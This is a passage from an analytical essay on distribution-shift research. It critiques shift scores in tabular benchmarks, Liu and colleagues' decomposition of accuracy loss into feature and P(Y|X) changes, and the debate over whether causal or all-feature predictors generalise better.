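The label-shift score is the easiest to interpret, because in several tasks it is the square of the change in how common the label is. If that also holds for public coverage, the share of people with public insurance differs by about 41 percentage points between those with and without a disability. The constant predictor's loss should equal the change exactly, but for four tasks the figures clearly conflict. The scores for poverty, homework, diabetes and hypertension imply changes of about 27, 26, 18 and 5 points, but the constant predictor loses only 21.6, 13.2, 4.7 and 1.4. The true change in the poverty task may therefore be closer to 22 points. An accidental swap of the diabetes and hypertension scores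 would explain the conflict for diabetes but not for hypertension.

The covariate-shift score is an *optimal transport* distance, which treats each domain as a cloud of points and measures the least effort needed to move one cloud onto the other. The concept-shift score, FDD, appears to be a Fréchet distance, which usually compares the averages and spreads of two clouds of points.

These distances depend on units and on the number of columns. If a table records income in cents instead of dollars, the squared distance along that column grows 10,000-fold, even though the relationships between variables haven't changed. The intensive-care tables have 7,491 columns, which may help explain their very high scores. But units cannot explain all the differences in scores, since the public-coverage table includes income in dollars and scores 4.06 for concept shift, while the unemployment table has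 no column in dollars and scores 13.4 million.

The two intensive-care tasks have the same patients, columns and domains, so their features shift by the same amount and their covariate scores should match. The scores differ by about 14%, perhaps because the calculation also uses the labels or a random sample of rows. The scores are therefore not reliable enough to show that the food-stamps task has 450 times as much concept shift as the income task, or that the diabetes task has almost none.

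Even accurate scores would not show which mechanism had changed. Reddy and colleagues note that if a hidden confounder affects both the features and the target, a change in its distribution alone can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once.

Nastl and Hardt calculated the scores after choosing the causal features and running the main experiments, so the scores could not have biased the choice of features. But they also did not use the scores to select tasks with strong shifts or to predict in advance where causal features should perform better.

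### How often the relationship itself changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of a model's loss comes from a change in P(Y | X). They compared places by means of a shared population S, which gives most weight to combinations of answers that are common in both. Let P be the training population and Q the new one, and let L_P(x) and L_Q(x) be the model's average loss in each among people with answers x. The total increase in loss splits into three parts:

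$$\underbrace{E_S[L_P]-E_P[L_P]}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{E_S[L_Q]-E_S[L_P]}_{\text{relationship}}+\underbrace{E_Q[L_Q]-E_S[L_Q]}_{\text{features}}$$

The middle part holds people's answers fixed and changes only how the target depends on them.

They found 169 pairs of places in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In their introduction, they attribute 80% of these losses mainly to a changed relationship. In their results, they report that this change accounts for over half the loss in 87.2% of pairs. The table shows the examples they examined most closely. R² measures how well a straight line predicts new-domain accuracy from training-domain accuracy, across 22 methods with 200 settings each.

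| Shift | Loss of accuracy | Part due to P(Y \| X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving home, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public coverage, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
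| Public coverage, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by resampling because natural shifts that came mainly from changes in the features were rare in their data. The 2010–2017 result shows that a split by time is not always harder than a split by place.

The figures of 80% and 87.2% apply to large losses, not to shifts in general. In five widely used benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained on the largest group by sex and race and tested on the smallest. Their measure was *relative regret*, the extra error compared with the best model for the new group:

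(error of the old model ÷ error of the best model for the new group) − 1.

Relative regret is the percentage by which the old model's error rate on the new group exceeds that of the best possible model. If the old model is wrong for 22% of the group and the best possible model for 20%, relative regret is 10%. Unlike the shift gap, it does not rise merely because the new group is harder to predict. Relative regret was small in all five benchmarks, one of which uses the same health survey as the diabetes task, so the diabetes split by race is more likely to be mild too.

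The New England income task also looks mild beside these examples. Tuned boosted trees lost 1.25 points there, far below the 8-point threshold. So the 16 tasks include some shifts that are milder than others available in the same census data.

But a stronger shift would not necessarily favour predictors restricted to causal features. As in the simulations, the result depends on whether the shift changes how an effect of the target arises or changes the distribution of a missing cause. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are usually the reason, but their decomposition does not separate the two cases.

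A case study by Liu and colleagues fits the missing-variable explanation. A boosted-tree model trained on Californian income data scored 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When they added a column for English proficiency, accuracy rose to 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which reduced the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1. Limited English is presumably relevant to many more predictions in Puerto Rico. A modeller who judged columns by their value in California would have seen almost no reason to include this one. Nastl and Hardt also leave it off their strict causal list for income, because people may need money to pay for language courses. Liu and colleagues describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

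Census data could support a much broader comparison. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 shifts between places, which matches the number of ordered pairs of 51 places across three prediction tasks. Comparing causal and all-feature predictors on that many shifts could show whether their ranking depends on the size and type of shift, which one split per task cannot show.

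### When an optimal classifier stays optimal

Nastl and Hardt suggest why using all features works so well. They assume that every domain is a *positive reweighting* of the others, meaning that the same kinds of rows occur everywhere and only their frequencies differ. Under this assumption, they argue, the classifier with the lowest possible error in one domain has the lowest possible error in all of them. Boosted trees often come close to that optimum on tables with few columns, so it would be sensible to approximate it using every available column.

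The argument needs an extra condition. Let w(x, y) be the factor by which a new domain multiplies the frequency of rows with features x and label y. The odds that Y = 1 become

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}}(x)=\text{odds}_{\text{old}}(x)\times\frac{w(x,1)}{w(x,0)}$$

If the weights depend only on the features, the last fraction is 1, so the odds and the best classifier stay the same. The best classifier also stays the same if the features almost determine the label, because the odds are then so far from 1 that moderate weights cannot move them past 1.

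A predictor that works well in the original domain can fail in a new one if P(Y | x) changes. Suppose P(Y = 1 | x) is 0.6, so the best prediction is "yes". If the new domain doubles the weight of rows with Y = 0, the probability falls to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.43, and the best prediction becomes "no". This reverses the prediction for every x whose original probability is between one half and two thirds.

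The effect can be large in the public coverage task, where coverage rates of 22% for people without a disability and 63% for people with one would roughly fit the plots and the label-shift score. If the weights depended only on the label, they would multiply everyone's odds of coverage by about six. A person with a 30% probability of coverage in the training domain would have a 72% probability in the new one, and the best classifier for the new domain would predict coverage above a training probability of about 14% instead of 50%. The reweighting argument cannot explain why the all-feature predictor did at least as well as the causal one in this task.

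Where the weights do depend only on recorded features, the argument supports using all columns even more strongly than Nastl and Hardt claim. For example, an income model might be trained on the general population and then used at a clinic where every patient has Medicaid. If the model includes the Medicaid column, only the distribution of the features changes, and P(Y | x) stays the same. P(Y | x) does change for a model with only the causal features (age, sex, race and place of birth). That model will overestimate incomes, because people with the same four answers earn less on average if they are on Medicaid.

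### When accuracies rise together

Proponents of causal methods can object that these benchmarks could not have shown the benefit of causal features. Salaudeen and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argued that a benchmark cannot reveal whether a model relies on unstable correlations if models with higher in-domain accuracy also have higher accuracy in the new domain, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

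The two-column example from the first section shows why. X, the cause, matches the label 75% of the time everywhere, while S, the effect, matches it 90% of the time in training and a share q of the time in the new domain. Consider a family of models that follow S for a randomly chosen fraction r of the rows and X for the rest. Their accuracies are

in-domain: 0.75 + 0.15r

out-of-domain: 0.75 + (q − 0.75)r.

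All these models lie on a straight line with slope (q − 0.75) ÷ 0.15. At q = 0.8 the slope is +1/3, and the models that rely most on S do best in both domains. At q = 0.6 the slope is −1, and the same models do best in training and worst in the new domain. The slope is positive exactly when S still helps in the new domain. A benchmark with a positive slope therefore cannot distinguish a model that is safe under every shift from one that would do much worse if q fell further.

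This supports the objection but also exposes a difficulty with it. In this example, the slope is negative only under a shift in which the causal predictor wins, so accepting only benchmarks with a negative slope would settle the result in advance. Such benchmarks could test whether a method finds the causal column, but not how often that column is the better choice in practice.

The tabular evidence is mixed. In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rise together across TableShift, the source of most of the 16 tasks, although differences between tasks account for part of that correlation. Liu and colleagues found a much weaker correlation where P(Y | X) changed a lot, with an R² of 0.04 for traffic accidents in Oregon. A low R² means that in-domain accuracy is a poor guide to which model will do best out of domain, but not that the slope is negative or that causal features would do better. The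 comparison would still be worth repeating on such shifts, because they favour all-feature predictors less predictably.

### The burden of proof

Nastl and Hardt reply that proponents of causal techniques should supply real benchmark datasets where those techniques succeed. That is a reasonable position for a health agency choosing a model for the next region, because the agency faces shifts much like those in the 16 tasks, and the mere possibility of a worse shift does not justify giving up accuracy.

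Benchmark evidence is less persuasive when one failure would be very harmful or when the future differs from the past in a known way. An agency that knows Medicaid rules are about to change has a specific reason to distrust the Medicaid column, despite good results in New England. But that reason applies only to that column and does not support discarding every non-causal column.

Real examples in favour of causal methods come mainly from images. Besides the pneumonia and record-system cases, Nastl and Hardt point to promising results on the image sets Terra Incognita (photographs of wild animals) and Spurious PACS. Behnam and Wang (2026) report that their method beat methods with a fixed type of invariance on the coloured digits and reached state-of-the-art accuracy on three established image benchmarks. These results are evidence of success on real data, but they come from existing image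 collections, and Nastl and Hardt asked for a new tabular benchmark.

Reddy and colleagues describe a less favourable case, involving a method by Eastwood and colleagues that keeps unstable features but readjusts their use with unlabelled data from the new domain. Ordinary training remained competitive with this method on a real medical dataset not built for this problem.

A convincing tabular benchmark would need a documented change in what determines one of the target's effects, while the target and its main causes stay comparable. The Medicaid rule of 2020 is one candidate, since the census survey recorded income and coverage both before and during the pandemic. Incomes and jobs also changed in those years, so researchers would have to separate the effects of the new rule from those of the recession. They should also compare the causal predictor with a model that drops only the Medicaid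 column, because that model might avoid the same failure while losing much less accuracy.
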